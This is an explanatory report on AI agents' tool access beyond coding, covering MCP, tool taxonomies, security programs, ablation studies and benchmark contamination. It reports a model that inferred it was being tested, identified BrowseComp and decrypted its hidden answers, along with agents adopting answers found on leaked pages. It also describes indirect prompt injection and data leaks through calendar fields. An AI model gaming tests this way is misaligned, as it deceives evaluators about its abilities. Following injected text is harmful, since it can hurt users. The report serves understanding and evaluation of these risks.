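# Tool access for AI agents beyond coding: web search, data retrieval and security tools

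## What tools an AI agent can be given

An AI agent is a language model that acts by using tools. The model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and images and produces text. A tool is an outside program or service that the model can call, such as a search engine, a company's stock database, an email account, a payment service, or a program that looks for weak points in a computer network. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, which gives the loop a stopping point.

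The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes what happens without tools: the model suggests a list of steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email, while the model works from an incomplete picture of what has happened. Tools let the agent take those steps itself. NIST, the US standards institute, considers agents' practical usefulness to be limited by their access to outside systems and internal data. That access also creates danger, because an agent's mistake, such as a wrong payment, can take effect without a person first acting on it, as they would have to with a wrong answer in a chat window.

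About two thirds of the tools that developers publish for agents are for software development and other computing work, according to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Many of the others let agents search, fetch data, send messages or move money, and so involve people and property that a coding assistant seldom deals with.

### The agent loop

In a submission to NIST, Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, divided a working agent into four layers: the model, the tools, the harness and the environment. The harness is ordinary software that carries messages between the model and the tools and keeps the process going. The environment is the computer, or isolated part of a computer, where everything runs.

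The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of every available tool. In the format set out in OpenAI's *Function calling*, each description contains the tool's name, a note on when to use it and a list of its inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request with the tool's name and inputs, then stops. The harness runs the tool, adds the result, typically a string of text, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then writes either another request or a final answer, which ends the loop.

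Suppose the manager of a garden centre asks an agent which plants to bring indoors tonight. The agent has a web search tool and a tool that queries the stock database. The model's training data doesn't include tonight's forecast, so it first requests a search for the overnight low in that town. The harness runs the search and returns a few lines from a weather site, which give a low of minus six degrees. The model needed that figure to write a useful database query. It now requests every plant standing outdoors whose lowest safe temperature is above minus six, and the database returns two rows, 34 lemon trees and 12 bougainvilleas. On its third pass, the model turns these results into advice for the manager, who hasn't had to use either tool. If the query had contained a mistake, the database would have returned an error message as text, and the model could have corrected the query and tried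 again.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Every action therefore passes through software outside the model, which can log a request, hold it until a person approves, or refuse it. How much of this a developer can do depends on where the tool runs. The garden centre's own code runs the stock query, but Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, where the model may search several times before the developer's program receives anything.

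An agent can be given only a limited number of tools, because their descriptions take up room in the text the model has to process. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 at the start of a turn, with a separate function for looking up rarely used ones.

### From a text browser to a common standard

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage and stop. Training on ordinary text had not taught the model to use these commands, so people recorded about 6,000 demonstrations for it to imitate. Most were browsing sessions on questions from a Reddit forum. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time.

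In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) put up to six worked examples in the prompt, each alternating between written thoughts, actions and their results, and the model continued the pattern. The model invented less when it could use a simple Wikipedia lookup. On questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures the researchers examined when the model reasoned alone, and none when it could search. Its overall score on those questions was still slightly lower with the tool. In 23% of the failures with the tool, the search had returned nothing useful, and the model had trouble recovering.

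Researchers dispute why the pattern works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains in a text game to how closely the worked examples resemble the test problems, and finds no benefit from mixing thoughts with actions. This objection concerns planning, and a loop is still needed when one request depends on the result of an earlier one, as in the garden centre example.

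*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to call five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar. The model first inserted possible calls into a large body of ordinary text, and the researchers ran them. They kept a call if seeing it with its result reduced the model's error in predicting the following words by at least a set threshold. The comparison was with the model's error when it saw either no call or the call without its result, whichever error was lower. After further training on the text with the remaining calls, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at filling in missing facts. It could make only one call per question, so there was no loop. Today's models combine the training with the loop. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude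 on thousands of successful runs that use the exact request formats of its standard tools.

Each of these systems had its own way of connecting tools. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them. A developer wraps a calendar, a database or a browser in a small program called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can then get a list of the server's tools and call them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* compares MCP to a universal plug. Anthropic handed the standard to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in late 2025, and by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. The version released that month makes every request self-contained and lets a server interrupt a call to get the user's input,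 such as confirmation of a query that would delete data.

The Model Context Protocol project's draft text on tools recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It does not prescribe a particular way of asking the person.

### Reading, reasoning and acting

Search tools return pages or snippets from the open web, which anyone may have written. Retrieval tools do the same for a closed collection, such as a firm's contracts or customer database, so the material is more trustworthy and often more confidential. Browser and computer control tools let the agent view a screen, click and type, roughly as a person at a desk would. Messaging and payment tools send messages or money to a recipient. Security tools look for or exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

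*Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), groups these tools differently, by what they enable the model to do. The taxonomy came out of a workshop with about 140 experts. Perception tools, such as web search, database queries and monitoring, only read information. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, simulations and memory, help the model work on information it already has. Action tools change something outside the model, for example by logging in, running code, editing a calendar, making a phone call or moving a robot arm.

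A second scheme in the same publication classifies tools by how much they can modify and whether they operate in a trustworthy environment. The examples are NIST's, lightly reworded.

| Surroundings | Read only | Limited changes | Unrestricted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieval from a chosen set of documents | Use of a single application | Coding agent in a trusted code collection |
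| Untrusted | Research on the open web | Browser use | Control of a whole computer |

A browser can belong to more than one class of tool, since an agent can use it to read a page or to press a button that may place an order. A command line, the window in which a user types instructions directly to the computer, has an even wider range of uses. An agent can use it to list files, do calculations with their contents, delete them or send them to another machine. WebGPT shows how small the difference can be between a tool that reads and one that acts. Its browser could only search and follow existing links, so Nakano and colleagues judged the danger of side effects very low. They pointed out that with access to web forms, the same model could have edited Wikipedia to build a reliable-looking source for its own answer.

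Narrow tools can also send information out. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with no email tool that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Even a search, which is meant only to retrieve information, sends out a query that may contain something the agent has just read in a private file. The Model Context Protocol draft advises showing users the inputs before a call goes out, to guard against this kind of leak.

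Experts also have trouble classifying tools. Stein had a language model label tools using CAISI's scheme and asked human experts to check samples. The experts agreed with the model's choice between perception, reasoning and action 81% of the time, and with its choice between narrow and general 72% of the time. After correcting for chance, agreement scored 0.7 on the first choice and 0.3 on the second. The label on a ticket-search tool therefore has some value, but it is safest to count a browser or a command line as an action tool, whatever its owner installed it for.

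### Security programs

Scanners, password crackers and exploitation frameworks are much older than language-model agents, and security staff use them every day.

A scanner checks which machines and services on a network respond to outside contact and whether they have known weaknesses. An administrator with a thousand computers can use a scanner to find the three that missed an update.

Password crackers recover passwords by testing many guesses quickly. Organisations run them on their own stored passwords to find weak ones before somebody else does, and investigators use them to open locked files.

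An exploitation framework is a collection of ready-made attacks on known weaknesses, all run in the same way. Testers use it to check whether a weakness found by a scanner would let an intruder in. Often it would not, so the repair can wait.

Defenders use the same programs as attackers because both want to know where someone could get in. The same list of weaknesses can guide repairs or an attack, and a defence is poorly tested if it has only faced weaker tools than attackers have. The two uses differ in whether the system's owner has given permission, though the programs run the same way in either case. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Before it begins, the owner and the tester agree on a scope, which defines the systems the tester may touch and the actions the tester may take there.

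CAISI's taxonomy has no category for security programs, which would fall under several of its existing ones. A scanner mostly reads data, though its traffic can disrupt fragile equipment. A password cracker works on data the agent already has, so it formally counts as a reasoning tool, like a calculator, but its output may give access to someone's account. An exploitation framework acts on other systems. Stein identifies password-guessing programs as narrow tools that could lower the barriers to crime if agents used them widely, and proposes monitoring their adoption for early signs of new criminal capabilities.

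Researchers can measure what an agent can do with these programs by using capture-the-flag tasks or cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task, the simplest test, is a security exercise in which the solver must obtain a hidden piece of text. It is easy to grade because the solver either has the text or does not. The task is also built so that a way in always exists, which is not guaranteed in a real network. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practice or testing, with its own machines and accounts, where the agent has to carry out many connected steps to get from one system to the next.

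Both kinds of test normally run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. An agent that has to download a program or look something up during the test needs some outside access, and whoever sets up the sandbox decides how much to allow.

### Four questions for a risk profile

An agent's risk profile describes what harm the agent could do, how likely that harm is, who could cause it, and whether anyone could repair it. To draw one up, it is enough to ask what the agent can do, what it can access, what people can undo afterwards, and who can influence it.

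Stein calls the set of actions open to an agent its action space, and defines it by the agent's tools. How well the agent uses that space depends on the model, and how freely depends on the settings its owner has chosen. A list of tools can understate what an agent can do, because tools can be combined. Anthropic describes an agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information, all of which it has permission to read.

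A tool's reach is the set of accounts, files, networks and people that an agent can access or contact through it. Two copies of the same tool can differ enormously in reach. An email tool may open one folder or an entire mailbox, and a payment tool may pay three approved suppliers or anyone. Developers can narrow reach without removing the tool. OpenAI advises that when a program already knows which order a customer is asking about, the program should supply the order number to the refund tool instead of having the model fill it in. The model then cannot refund the wrong order by entering the wrong number. The environment the agent runs in sets the outermost limit on reach. As Anthropic argues, the same failure by the same model can have very different consequences in a tight sandbox and on a machine full of stored passwords.

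Participants in the workshop behind NIST's taxonomy suggested sorting tools by risk, and one question they listed was whether a tool's actions are reversible. A database query leaves the database unchanged. A deleted file may be recoverable if there is a backup, so reversibility often depends on how the owner stores data, not just on the tool. A sent email cannot be taken back, and the UK AI Security Institute singles out cryptocurrency tools for the same reason, since a transfer may be impossible to reverse. Leaking a customer list to a stranger is also irreversible, even if the agent has only reading tools.

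An agent's user, the developer who wrote its instructions and the company that supplies its model can all influence it. So can whoever operates a tool it uses, because the agent reads what the tool returns. The Model Context Protocol draft tells developers to distrust even a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a server they trust. Anyone who can write something the agent may read can also influence it, and on the open web that includes everyone. An attacker who hides instructions in such material is attempting indirect prompt injection.

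These answers change together when an agent gets new tools. The garden centre's agent can currently search the web and read a stock list, so a false weather page could at worst cause the centre to lose some lemon trees to frost. If the centre also gives the agent an email account and the customer database so that it can warn buyers about frost, a web page written by a stranger could cause it to email several thousand people.

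## Experiments with web search and data retrieval

Researchers use ablations to measure what search adds to a model. An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes. In this case, researchers give a model the same questions with and without the search tool and compare the scores. The difference depends heavily on the questions. On some tests a model without search gets almost nothing right, and on others the tool barely changes the score.

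### Having a search tool and knowing how to use it

OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test for agents that browse the web, in April 2025. Each of its 1,266 questions has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. A typical question gives several loose clues that together fit only one person, event or publication, so a single search rarely finds the answer.

Models of that year could answer hardly any of these questions from memory. *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports near-zero scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 without web access. The paper's agent, which used DeepSeek-R1 to direct a browsing system, scored about 30%.

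*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared two agents with search access on 60 BrowseComp questions, both running on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The first answered none of the questions. The second, which its developers had designed to satisfy every condition in a BrowseComp question, answered six. The sample is small, but since both agents had the same model and could search, the improvement most likely came from the search procedure.

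A medical test modelled on BrowseComp gave similar results with stronger models. In *MedBrowseComp* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered 19 of 50 questions with ordinary search and 25.5 as a "deep research" agent, which can read what it has found and search again. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 14 to 24.5. The difference was largest on questions that required four or five linked facts, where repeated searching more than doubled the score. *MedBrowseComp* also tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers, on a larger set of 605 questions. This helped overall, but less as the number of linked facts grew, which makes sense because the second search often depends on what the first one found.

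By June 2026, BrowseComp had little room left to measure improvement in the leading models. Developers reported scores of 84.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 84.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 (R&D World, 2026). When several copies of a model worked on a question together, Opus 4.8 scored 88.5% and Mythos 5 scored 93.3%.

Training a model to do research can also improve its performance when its search tool is switched off. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions with and without search. They also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, the general model from which Alibaba had trained the agent. They measured the percentage of correct answers.

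| Question set | General model, no search | Research agent, search off | Research agent, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 83.6 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| MMLU, medical part | 89.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 67.5 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedMCQA | 70.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 21.8 | 28.5 | 40.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 12.8 | 15.4 | 24.8 |

On MedQA and Medbullets, the research training added more than the search tool did. The finished agent scored 7.7 points higher than the general model on MedQA, but switching search on added only 2.3 of those points, so comparing only those two would overstate the effect of search. On MedMCQA and the two hardest sets, most of the improvement came from search, although some of it came from pages that contained the test's answers.

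### Humanity's Last Exam

BrowseComp's questions require search. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic subjects, which a sufficiently knowledgeable model could in principle answer without tools. Developers often publish scores for it both with and without tools, so readers can track how much tools help across several generations of models.

The figures below come from the developers. Wang and colleagues cite the figures for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, and R&D World cites those for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models. Vellum, a software company, reproduces the rest from the table Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The last column shows the gain divided by the percentage of questions the model missed without tools.

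| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13% |
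| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10% |

Models that do better without tools tend to gain less from them. This is partly because they miss fewer questions, which leaves less room for improvement. But the share of missed questions that models get right with tools has also fallen, from about 18% to about 10%. Stronger models may already know most of what a search would find, and the questions they still miss may need reasoning that isn't on any web page. Developers may also have become better at blocking pages that give away the answers.

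In the "with tools" setting, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and call tools from within its code, according to the summary page *Humanity's Last Exam*. The software around it also condensed its working notes every 50,000 tokens (pieces of words), so that it could continue for up to 3 million. Some of its 7.9 points may therefore have come from calculation or longer reasoning rather than search.

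### Converting a tool's gain into training compute

Score gains are hard to compare across tests, since five points may be trivial on one test and enormous on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggested a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a tool, and a model without the tool would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C. A gain of 5 means that the tool improves the score as much as multiplying the training compute by five would.

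Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to tools, prompting methods and other improvements that developers can make after the main training. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold one.

Toolformer, with its tools, beat GPT-3 at filling in missing facts, though its underlying model took far less compute to train. A common approximation puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Toolformer's underlying model had 6.7 billion parameters and trained on about 400 billion tokens, which gives roughly 1.6 × 10²² operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³, or 20 times as many. On this task, the tools therefore improved performance as much as increasing training compute by a factor of at least about 20, assuming that the smaller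 model would have needed GPT-3's compute to match GPT-3 without tools.

That assumption is doubtful, because the two models were trained on different text and with somewhat different methods. The figure also applies to only one task. On general-knowledge questions, Toolformer with its Wikipedia search still did worse than GPT-3, so by the same reasoning its gain there was below 20. For the missing facts, Toolformer relied on a question-answering tool that was itself a trained language model, and the ratio leaves out the training of that second model.

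The ratio can't be calculated for some questions. No amount of past training would tell the garden centre's agent tonight's forecast, for example, so C′ doesn't exist. The ratio also ignores the cost of running the agent. A developer pays for extra training once, but reading forty pages to answer a question adds to the cost of every answer.

### When the search finds the answer sheet

A test that lets an agent search the web is meant to measure whether the agent can find evidence and work out an answer from it. But researchers put their test questions online, and exam-preparation sites and forums copy them, so an agent that searches for a question may find it posted with the answer. Wang and colleagues call this search-time contamination.

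The researchers distinguish three degrees to which web search can expose an agent to test material. In the mildest, the search results include sites that host test questions, such as the data-sharing platform Hugging Face or the flashcard site Quizlet. In the second, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or the passage it is based on, but not the answer. In the worst, the page contains both the question and the answer. To detect the worst kind, the researchers had another language model read what the agent had retrieved. Compared with human labels on one question set, this model raised no false alarms but missed about one case in six.

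On MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and nearly always used them. In the largest group of such cases, it answered 97.5% correctly. In one logged run on another exam, Tongyi DeepResearch found the answer on the homework site Chegg, dropped its own line of reasoning and adopted that answer. Commercial agents have the same problem. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

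Wang and colleagues estimate that this contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That is about the gap between the agent's score on all 149 of those questions, 24.8%, and its score on the ones where no suspicious site turned up, 20.8%. This comparison assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard, but they may not be. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions without suspicious sites, perhaps because it searched longer on hard questions and so found more of those sites. On those benchmarks, the same subtraction would suggest that contamination lowers the agent's score.

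A different rough estimate comes from MedMCQA. If the agent's accuracy on the leaked questions would have been 72.5% without the leaks, the same as its accuracy without search, and the leaks raised it to 100%, then leaked answers would account for just under 7 of the 15 points that search added. More than half the gain would remain, even on this badly contaminated test.

Developers take precautions against models finding benchmark answers online. For Mythos Preview's run on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the questions, had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs of a retrieved answer, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. Such corrections can be tiny, as when Anthropic (2026) lowered Opus 4.6's own with-tools score from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector flagged three more cases of cheating. The change appears in the changelog of the model's system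 card, its published safety and performance report.

Blocking known pages doesn't help when an agent deliberately seeks out the answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) summarises an incident Anthropic reported from its own testing. Without being told which test it was taking, Opus 4.6 inferred that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp, and decrypted the hidden answers. One such run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. Unintended solutions of this general kind occurred 0.24% of the time when one agent worked alone and 0.87% when several worked together. If those are shares of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, they amount to about 3 and 11 questions, too few to explain any of the high scores of 2026. The incident matters more as evidence that agents can use ordinary research tools for purposes their testers didn't intend.

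### Tool calls that change nothing

Even without leaked answers, a tool call may contribute nothing to the correct answer that follows it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked what a glove in a street-food photograph is made of. The agent writes a short program, runs it and answers correctly. But the program only displayed the same photograph again, and a model without tools answered correctly at the first attempt.

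The researchers studied two open agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, that answer questions about images. Both can use a code interpreter to crop or edit the image and do calculations. The tests covered photographs, printed text, charts and mathematical problems. Each agent worked first with the tool, then under instructions to reason only in words. For comparison, the researchers also trained a third model on similar data with all tool calls removed.

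About 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with its tool were also solved in at least one of the two settings without it, as were 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with its tool. These percentages slightly overstate tool-free performance, because a problem counts if either of two different systems gets it right. Comparing each agent only with its own tool-free version avoids this, and the tool looks no better in that comparison. On problems where DeepEyesV2 called its tool, access to the tool turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.3% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.4%. Thyme's figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. The only large net benefit was for Thyme on mathematical problems, where 22.0% of answers changed from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong, but Thyme called its tool on only 123 of these problems.

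Guo and colleagues then tested the code and the result of each tool call separately. One version kept the agent's code in the record but blanked out the result, and the other kept the result but deleted the code. They measured how often each version agreed with the complete agent, meaning that both got a problem right or both got it wrong. For DeepEyesV2 on photographs, the code-only version agreed 90.0% of the time. The result-only version agreed 82.8% of the time, no more than when the agent had no tool at all. Writing the code therefore seems to have influenced this agent's answers more than anything the code returned. Thyme relied slightly more on the results, though on photographs both versions agreed with the complete agent more than 99% of the time.

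These percentages can't be assumed to hold for web search. An image agent already has the picture, and cropping it adds no new facts, whereas a BrowseComp question requires facts the model mostly doesn't know. Both agents are also small by current standards. The method still applies, though. A log full of searches doesn't prove that searching helped, and the only way to find out is to remove the tool and see which answers change.

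### Failures after the right tool is available

*Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether agents fail mainly because they choose the wrong tools. It used 427 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents work with real MCP servers and normally have to pick the useful tools from a list that also contains irrelevant ones. The researchers removed the irrelevant tools, so that each of five agents had exactly the tools its task required. If choosing the wrong tools were the main cause of failure, this change would prevent most failures.

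The gains were modest, and the many failures that remained fell into four groups. Some agents stopped too early or lost track of the steps, some sent imprecise or wrong requests, and some got the right evidence but used it badly. In the other cases, something broke while the tools were running. In the garden centre, an agent might query the stock database for the wrong temperature, or get the correct list but leave the bougainvilleas out of its advice.

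The researchers also tried giving the agents hints about what evidence was still missing and which tools to use next. Hints during the work helped more than feedback on a finished answer. But many failures persisted or moved to a later step. For example, an agent that now fetched the right data then misread it.

The benchmark's own analysis fits these results. Across 20 models and about 6,900 failures, *MCP-Atlas* (2026) attributes 36.7% to tool use and 63.3% to what it calls cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding the task, stopping before collecting enough evidence, or combining the evidence wrongly. Weaker models often collected no evidence. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool call in 40.1% of its failed attempts, though the tasks required outside information. When the newest models fail, they mostly finish the sequence of calls and then misreport or wrongly combine what they collected.

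A better model can therefore do more with tools that an organisation installed long ago, and an inventory of those tools wouldn't show that the agent's abilities had grown.

### Identifying anonymous people

Besides the hostile text that an agent may encounter in search results, retrieval carries the risk that an agent could identify some of the many people who write online under a pseudonym. Their comments often contain enough small facts to identify them, but until recently someone had to spend hours collecting and comparing those facts, which was rarely worth the effort.

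*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) measured how much protection pseudonyms still offer online. In one part of the study, an agent with full internet access received pseudonymous profiles and conversations. Some came from users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and others from participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which Claude interviewed people about their use of AI. The agent identified people in both groups with high precision, doing work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

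The other part measured success rates on closed collections of profiles for which the researchers knew the correct matches. One collection paired Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles. A second contained people who wrote in different film communities on Reddit. For the third, the researchers split each user's Reddit history into an earlier and a later part and treated the two as separate people, to see whether the system could match them.

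In the best case, the language-model system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found close to none at the same precision. At those rates, if a thousand pseudonymous users each had a matching profile in the collection, the system would match 680 of them correctly and about 75 others to the wrong profile. One user's Reddit history split in two is probably easier to match than two accounts that someone has deliberately kept separate, so 68% shouldn't be read as the odds for any particular person.

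Both methods worked from the same profiles, so the difference comes from the language model's ability to interpret ordinary writing. The new system can use whatever people have posted, whereas earlier work, such as the re-identification of Netflix customers from their film ratings, needed data in a fixed structure.

A search agent that can't send messages or change files can still tell its user who wrote an anonymous post criticizing an employer. An approval step for emails and payments wouldn't catch this, and the writer can't become anonymous again. Someone the agent names by mistake has no easy remedy either, and may never learn why strangers are angry at them.

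## Experiments that change an agent's security tools

When an agent uses a password cracker, the program guesses the passwords, while the model decides whether to run it and what to do with any password it finds. Many security tools divide the work similarly, so an agent's success may come from the program, the model or the combination. Ablating the tools, and sometimes the model, can help determine which.

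### What a password cracker adds

The number of possible passwords grows exponentially with length. If each of L characters can take k values, there are k^L possible passwords. With the 26 lower-case letters, eight characters give 26⁸, or about 209 billion passwords, and twelve give 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion. Each extra letter multiplies the number of passwords by 26, so four extra letters multiply it by about 457,000. A program that could try every eight-letter password in one minute would need about 317 days to try every twelve-letter one.

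A better model can't change this arithmetic. Running several copies of the model doesn't help much if they share one processor. In *OpenSage*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this as one reason they didn't let their agent create helpers on a set of command-line tasks, some of which needed heavy computation such as password guessing.

But a model can keep an agent from wasting those 317 days. Suppose a company asks an agent to check its employees' passwords, and the company's rules have required twelve random letters since last spring. The model can read the rules and run the cracker only on accounts created before then. When the cracker finds a weak password, the model can look up whose account it is, identify which systems the account opens, and draft a message asking the owner to change the password. The cracker by itself only produces a list of passwords, and without it the model could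 give only general advice about choosing better ones.

### Tools that an agent can replace

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes and similar public bodies, tested what happens when an agent loses a basic tool (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two open models, labelled E and F, two sets of security exercises, Cybench, with 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, and Intercode, with 79 easier tasks. The agents made ten attempts at each task. They normally had one tool for typing commands and another for running Python programs, and in the ablation the testers removed one or the other.

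Scores fell slightly. Model E's scores fell most without the command tool, while Model F scored about the same whichever tool was missing. The institutes also fitted a statistical model to all their runs, including those that varied the prompts and other settings, and found no significant effect from removing either tool.

The choice of exercises mattered far more. In one set of runs with both tools, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively. An agent that starts at about 10% can't lose many points, so Cybench could hardly have revealed a large effect.

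The agents did nearly as well as before because they found substitutes. The testers had removed the tools from the agents' list of available tools but left the underlying programs on the computer, and each agent could reach the missing program through its remaining tool. Model E also used a text editor about seven times as often when it lost the command tool.

With these substitutes in place of the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Part of the increase may have occurred because the instructions still mentioned the missing tools, and the agents sometimes kept trying to call them. Even so, a comparison of success rates alone would make the Python tool look nearly worthless, because it would leave out the difference in token use.

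A defensive agent performed similarly well with fewer tools. Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) simulated companies in *LEGION* whose computers recorded hundreds of thousands of events, such as logins, emails and file transfers. They hid traces of an attack among these records, along with harmless events that looked suspicious, such as an employee logging in from abroad. The agent received a short alert and had to work out what had happened, using at most 20 calls to the model. The full benchmark has 74 attack scenarios.

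The researchers ran the ablation with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated healthcare company with about 600,000 events. They first removed tools that did part of the investigation for the agent, such as one that listed risky users. They also made the threat-intelligence tool, which checks whether something such as a web address is known to be connected to attackers, less informative. In the most restricted version, the agent could only query the company's database and use threat intelligence. The table gives percentages for an agent that had to write down a thought before each action, as in ReAct. "Indicators" are details such as the attacker's web and email addresses.

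| Tools available | Attack events found | Expected conclusions reached | Attack indicators reported | Reported indicators that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 91 | 92 | 88 | 69 |
| No analysis tools | 88 | 90 | 82 | 72 |
| Database queries and threat intelligence | 84 | 89 | 83 | 70 |

The most restricted agent found 7 percentage points fewer of the attack events but reached almost as many of the expected conclusions. A second agent, which could decide when to reason, had a larger drop in conclusions, from 94% of those expected with the full set of tools to 86% with the smallest. Both agents kept access to the company's records, so the model could write a query to find the users that a removed tool would have listed.

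Amouyal and colleagues also tested a version that kept the tools but removed the model's choice of how to use them. A program made a fixed series of tool calls based on experts' instructions, and the model only wrote up the results. The ordinary agents did significantly better, which suggests that much of their success came from deciding what to look for next as the evidence came in.

Replacing the model affected false alarms much more than changing its tools did. With four other models in the thought-by-thought agent, the share of reported indicators that were correct ranged from 44% to 72%, while changing GPT-5.5's tools had changed that share by only 3 percentage points. The other models were tested with one simulated victim per scenario instead of five, so their figures are less certain.

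Some attacks remained hard for the agents even with all their tools. In one kind of invoice fraud, the attacker sent ordinary-looking emails over several weeks, and the agents found only 37% to 76% of the relevant events. They usually noticed the first suspicious one but didn't investigate far enough beyond it. More search tools might not help much, since the agents could already look up the later emails.

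### Specialised programs and missing context

Li and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed more specialised tools. Their OpenSage software lets a model write new tools during a task and create helper agents to use them. They tested it on CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known flaws in real programs. For each flaw, the agent must write an input that triggers it. Developers can also use that input to help check whether a repair works.

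The researchers replaced the entire tool system with a plain command line on 300 of these tasks, and the agent's success rate dropped substantially. The system had included programs for tracing how data moves through code and for trying large numbers of altered inputs, as well as a debugger, which pauses a program to show what it is doing.

In one recorded run, the agent misread a condition in the code, so its first input had no effect. A helper agent with a debugger found where the program took a different path from the one the first agent had expected. The first agent used this finding to correct its mistake, and its next input worked.

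The agent also wrote 39 tools over the 300 tasks, some of which generated inputs for a particular file format. The researchers couldn't test the supplied programs and the tool-writing separately, because the agent built new tools on top of existing ones and the same software managed both, so their experiment measures the combined value.

The OpenSage agent solved 60.2% of all 1,507 tasks, compared with 39.4% for an agent built with OpenHands, another system. Both used GPT-5, and the OpenHands agent had a higher reasoning effort setting. But the gap of almost 21 points also includes the benefit of OpenSage's helper agents. OpenSage's model sometimes tried to call tools or helpers that didn't exist, or gave a helper tools that didn't fit its job.

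The drop was larger than in the institutes' exercise, probably because an agent can quickly start Python from a command line but would need to do a lot of work to rebuild a mature debugger. An agent with internet access might download one instead, which could shrink the difference.

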